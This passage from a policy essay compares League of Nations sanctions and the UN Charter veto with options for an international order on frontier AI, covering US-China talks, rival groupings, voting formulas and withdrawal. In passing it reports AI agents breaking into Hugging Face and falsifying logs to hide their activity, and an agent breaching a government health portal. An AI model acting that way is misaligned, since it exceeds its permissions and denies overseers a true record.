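Blaming the powers outside the League is more plausible. Time's *The League Sanctions* observed that Japan, Germany and the United States "held the really decisive position". The oil experts agreed about the United States. But League members never stopped their own oil exports, so they never found out what the American government would have done in response. Britain and France could also have closed the Suez Canal without American help.

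Sanctions against Italy failed mainly because Britain and France were unwilling to do more, although they had the means to do much more. They also offered Italy a large part of its demands while it was still fighting. When the great powers agreed, as they did over the Greek invasion of Bulgaria in 1925, the League acted quickly under the same Covenant.

Britain and France had understandable reasons for not pressing Italy harder. The British navy expected to defeat Italy but feared losing ships that it might need against Japan. France feared Germany much more than Italy and was counting on Italian friendship. The absence of the United States made both governments more cautious. Their attempt to keep Italy's friendship harmed Ethiopia, and it failed.

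### What the drafters of 1944–45 changed

The governments that designed the United Nations knew this record. Britain, China, the Soviet Union and the United States discussed the new organisation at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, in 1944, but could not agree on voting. The Soviet Union wanted each great power to have a veto even in its own disputes, while Britain and the United States initially thought a party to a dispute should not vote. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on a compromise at Yalta in February 1945, and the San Francisco conference adopted it that June.

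Article 27 of the United Nations Charter required seven votes from the Security Council's eleven members for any decision, including the votes of all five permanent members on anything except procedure. Elected members thus lost the individual veto that Brazil had used against Germany in 1926. A party to a dispute had to abstain from decisions on its peaceful settlement, but could vote on sanctions or force.

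Had the UN Charter applied in 1935, with Italy as a permanent member of the Security Council, Italy would have had to abstain on a recommendation for settling the Wal-Wal dispute. But after the invasion, it could have vetoed both a finding of aggression and any sanctions. Expulsion also requires a Security Council recommendation, so no permanent member can be expelled against its will, as the Soviet Union was from the League in 1939.

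In a joint statement at San Francisco, the four governments defended the veto by arguing that permanent members could not be expected to take serious action to keep the peace under a decision they had opposed. They also said that the veto was not new, since the League's permanent members had always had one. That was misleading, because the Covenant had taken the veto away from parties to a dispute in the cases where they most wanted it.

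The UN Charter's drafters concluded that the League had lacked will, but they also changed how sanctions worked. They gave the Security Council power to order sanctions that bound every member, whereas the League's Co-ordination Committee could only propose them. They believed the great powers would accept such a strong body only if nobody could use it against them.

White considers the Covenant's rules potentially stronger than the Charter's at preventing a state from judging its own case. He notes that the Charter's duty to abstain has hardly affected the permanent members in practice, because each of them can veto a decision on whether a dispute exists and who the parties are. This is a loss compared with the Covenant. The events of 1935–36 support the drafters' view that nobody could coerce a great power unless the other great powers were willing to take the risk. But they do not show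 that a great power needed a veto over the finding against it, since fifty states judged Italy within a week.

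## What the record suggests for an international order on AI security

By late 2026 governments had not agreed on a treaty to control the most capable artificial intelligence systems, known as frontier models. They feared that these systems could help people attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, or could act outside their operators' control. The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, had begun to discuss these dangers with each other. Other governments wanted a say, and several groupings were competing for members. The designers of an international order for AI will have to decide which special rights to give the leading powers, as the League's founders did in 1919.

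### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a Washington summit in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would count. The White House announced that both leaders would now call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling it AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

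In mid-November the US-China channel for AI incidents was not yet working, and senior officials still contacted each other directly, the American state broadcaster VOA (2026) reported, citing Reuters. One reason may be that neither government runs the AI systems. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

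Events that summer had shown why a channel might be useful. Nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. They ran on models from OpenAI, an American company. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If agents like these had entered a Chinese power network, the United States would have had to convince China that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

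Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contained this understanding. China's account of the meeting mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. It also notes that Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control. The new understanding covers more than the 2024 one, but its terms are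 much less clear.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

### The governments outside the talks

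On 21 September, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland posted. It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It calls on governments to share reports of serious incidents, and on United Nations members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems reach certain levels of capability.

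The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the appeal at its launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Russia is not listed as a signatory either, so none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council signed at the launch. The appeal is not binding and, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, it creates no agency and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation.

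The American government has repeatedly opposed an institution of this kind. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" while also promising guardrails with Xi. He evidently objects less to limits he negotiates with one other leader than to those an international body could apply to American companies.

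Two larger groupings have formed around the leading powers. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for AI, including chips and minerals. In November 2026 it signed a declaration with nine partners, including Britain, India, Japan and South Korea, promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. China's rival project is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July (Gokce 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*).

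### An inner circle of two

Trump described the planned guardrails as something for "the two of us", a smaller group than the five powers that ran the Vienna settlement of 1815.

Two governments can exchange sensitive information with less risk of a leak than a larger group can, and they can move quickly if they want to. Trump has portrayed the United States and China as the only leading players in AI, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If he is right, an agreement between the two countries would cover most of the systems that worry other governments.

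But a bilateral channel can leave out an affected government, as the Australian breach shows. An American company's agent entered an Australian government system, and Australia has no part in the arrangement for reporting such incidents. The League gave its members a seat on the Council when their own interests were at stake. An AI agreement could likewise entitle any affected government to prompt notice and a part in discussing its own case. The notice need not include everything Washington and Beijing tell each other.

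A circle of two also has no third member to mediate. Four great powers could isolate France in 1840, but if China and the United States fall out, no majority can form within the circle. States outside it would have to mediate, and they could do so more easily if they already had some standing in the agreement.

### Seats that outlast the ranking

By the end of 1935, the permanent members of the League Council no longer included several of the strongest states. An AI council's membership could become outdated much faster. The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* reports that a new model from Mistral, a French company, outperforms some advanced Chinese models. This suggests that naming the leading powers in a treaty would be risky, even though one model does not make France China's equal in AI.

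The nuclear non-proliferation treaty did roughly that. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a device before 1 January 1967. India tested one in 1974 and has never joined.

A treaty could also set a test for membership instead of naming the members. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The IAEA's outgoing board designates some of the next board's members from among the states most advanced in nuclear technology, so those members can change without a new treaty.

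Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar (2025), of the research group Forethought, propose a different precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. They have in mind a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work as well as people can. Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. Under its interim agreement of 1964, the United States started with about 61 per cent of the votes. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more from other members, so the United States could block any decision but could not take important ones alone. Under the permanent agreement, which came into force in 1973, votes depended on how much each member used the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40 per cent.

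Intelsat's formula let voting power change with circumstances and gave the leading state a reason to join at the start. If an AI agreement copied the formula and tied votes to computing power, a government could gain influence by building more of it, even where the agreement was supposed to slow that growth. Satellites did not create this problem. It would be safer to base some seats on whether a state opens its laboratories and data centres to inspection.

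A formula would not prevent disappointments like Brazil's in 1926, but a state that fell short would know what it had to do to qualify.

### A vote on one's own conduct

Under the League Covenant, Japan's vote did not count when the Assembly judged the Manchuria dispute in 1933, whereas the UN Charter lets each permanent member of the Security Council veto action against itself. An AI institution investigating a company based in a leading state would also have to decide whether that state could vote on the case.

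Suppose a council of ten includes China and the United States, and China claims that an American company hid an incident that damaged Chinese networks. With a veto like the one in the UN Charter, the United States could stop any penalty. Under a rule like Article 15 of the Covenant, the votes of both parties would not count, and the other eight could make a finding. They would still have trouble acting on it, because the only member strong enough to put much pressure on the United States would be China, which brought the complaint.

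The League's handling of Italy in 1935 is a reason to separate findings from penalties. Its members judged Italy quickly and failed only when they had to enforce the judgment. For AI, technical inspectors could publish what happened without a vote by governments, which could then decide how to respond.

A finding might also be more useful against a company than it was against Japan or Italy. The European Union could keep a model out of its market without threatening American territory or security. But it would have to expect retaliation, and many European firms rely on American systems. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, told The Korea Times that access to advanced AI for countries such as Britain and Germany "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing".

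Inspectors would also need the accused state's cooperation, as the Lytton commission did in Manchuria. Investigators of an AI incident would need a company's records, but the agents at Hugging Face had falsified some of the logs. A treaty would therefore have to settle access before any government had something to hide.

### Choosing a friendlier forum

Italy got its way over Corfu in 1923 by moving the dispute to a friendlier body, and the leading AI powers have a similar choice of forums. The United States could take a complaint about stolen models to Pax Silica, where China has no voice. China could raise American restrictions on chip exports in WAICO, which the United States does not belong to. Each would probably get a sympathetic hearing, and neither would have to accept what the other's forum decided.

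The smaller states have tried to maintain ties with both groups. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026, became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later and signed the September appeal. Singapore signed the appeal and the Pax Silica declaration, and has said it is considering joining WAICO. The US State Department has warned that Pax Silica's trusted partners cannot take a substantial part in initiatives that promote a competing vision. If it enforces this, fewer governments will be able to carry proposals between the groups.

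UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's launch but argued there that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). A UN forum would be open to everyone, although the permanent members could still obstruct it in the Security Council. States need not share one organisation for every purpose. They could keep separate groups for trade and investment while agreeing that either party to a serious incident may bring it before the same investigators, much as either party to a dispute could invoke Article 15.

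### Reserved areas and changing rules

The Monroe Doctrine clause in the Covenant protected an American policy that nobody had defined. A similar clause in an AI agreement would most likely cover national security. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, and the United States was among the first to sign. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not require parties to apply its rules to activities that protect their national security interests, and no international body can overrule a government that claims this exemption.

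Some military exemption is probably unavoidable, since no major power will let foreigners inspect its war plans. But the same frontier model can write business software and look for weaknesses in an enemy's networks. If military use exempts the model itself, a government could shield its most dangerous systems by giving them to the army. A narrower clause would exempt military operations but still require safety tests on the underlying model. Trump and Xi's reported understanding does neither, because it concerns who takes part in a decision, not what the system can do. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

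AI rules would also need changing more often than borders did. Several proposals limit the computation a developer may use to train a model, but better methods let developers get the same ability from less. A fixed limit could therefore become too loose within a few years, or keep restricting systems that had turned out to be harmless. Article 19 of the Covenant never led to the revision of any treaty. Intelsat's founders planned for revision by agreeing in 1964 to negotiate permanent terms within a few years. An AI treaty could set a similar date for reviewing its members' rights, and let a technical body adjust the limits by a large majority in the meantime.

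Without such a procedure, states will get changes when they have something to bargain with. In November 2026 the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. China called this a breach of the two presidents' understandings but extended the suspension of its own export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, China was waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rules. China can wait because it could resume the curbs. Turkey was in a similarly strong position over the Straits in 1936, but most countries that depend on foreign AI are closer to Bolivia, which had little to offer Chile.

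### Leaving with the models

Japan left the League and kept Manchuria. A state leaving an AI agreement could keep the models it had trained, because a model is a file that its owner can copy. The state would also keep engineers who knew how to train the next one. In a joint project, a departing partner might leave with knowledge it could not have acquired alone.

Notice periods for withdrawal offer limited protection. The Covenant required two years' notice, and the Council of Europe's AI convention requires a little over three months. A long period gives the other members time to respond, but it also gives a hostile state continued access to shared information while it remains in the agreement, for long enough to develop a new generation of models.

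The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has tried to close this gap. Its 2025 proposal describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and track advanced chips. Under the draft treaty, a state may withdraw but is expected to help inspectors certify, during the notice period, that it will be unable to build dangerous systems afterwards. This addresses the right problem, but a government that wants to leave in order to build such systems has little reason to cooperate. The League's members did not hold Japan to the rule that it must meet its obligations before leaving.

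Control over supplies may be a better safeguard than a clause on withdrawal. Advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which use Dutch machines, so even the United States could not replace its data centres entirely on its own. Members could agree in advance to stop supplying any state that left. This would work against most countries but less well against China, which is building its own chip industry. Trump acknowledged in November that if America does not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". The suppliers would also lose sales, and League members never agreed to accept that kind of loss over oil.

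### Companies and software in place of fleets

When Russia promised in 1856 to keep no battle fleet in the Black Sea, the tsar owned the ships and other governments could watch the ports. Neither condition holds for AI. Private companies own most frontier models, and a government may not learn what its own companies' systems have done until after the damage. This weakens the comparison with Italy or Japan, because their armies attacked other states, while OpenAI's agents were not carrying out an American policy.

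The jurists who reviewed the Corfu crisis suggested a better rule for such cases, under which a state is responsible for a crime only if it was itself negligent. Applied to AI, this rule would make a government answerable for lax supervision of its companies, but not for every failure of their systems. It would also give governments a reason to require domestic incident reports, which the US-China channel needs anyway.

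Inspection is also harder, because an observer can see a large data centre from the air but not what its computers are running or for whom. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. On those figures, inspectors who counted only the chips that China had bought legally and installed at home would miss more than a third of its capacity. They would also need customer records from several countries. Software limits therefore require more intrusive checks than limits on warships did, and governments that distrust each other will be slower to accept those checks.

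### Including the leading powers without exempting them

The case for giving the United States and China special rights is mainly practical. The signatories of the September appeal can agree on standards, but the most advanced laboratories are elsewhere, much as Italy in 1936 could turn to oil from outside the League. Even modest talks depend on the mood in the two capitals. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump felt free to approve the AI discussions because he was confident of America's lead, and he considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support. Demanding now that both powers accept the same treatment as other states could end the talks.

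On the other hand, the danger is most likely to arise in the leading powers. An order that bound only the other states would have done nothing about the attack on Hugging Face, and it would repeat the Treaty of Berlin's double standard on religious minorities. Exempting the leading powers also gives other states a reason to seek the same status by building frontier models.

The record supports a middle course better than either of these positions. The great powers accepted some rules that applied to themselves. They joined a League that could judge them without counting their votes, and Britain and France stayed in it until it dissolved. But they would not fight or bear heavy losses to enforce its judgments on each other. An AI agreement could therefore reasonably give the United States and China permanent places in its talks and a veto over sanctions, but it should not let them veto an investigation,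 the publication of a finding or a warning to the state that was harmed.

Both governments might refuse even that. In 1945 the great powers insisted on a veto over whether to open an investigation, and neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any willingness to let outsiders judge its AI companies. Smaller governments would then have to start with what they control, such as access to their markets and incident reports from companies operating on their territory. The Netherlands, which signed the appeal, also licenses exports of the Dutch machines that the most advanced chip factories depend on.
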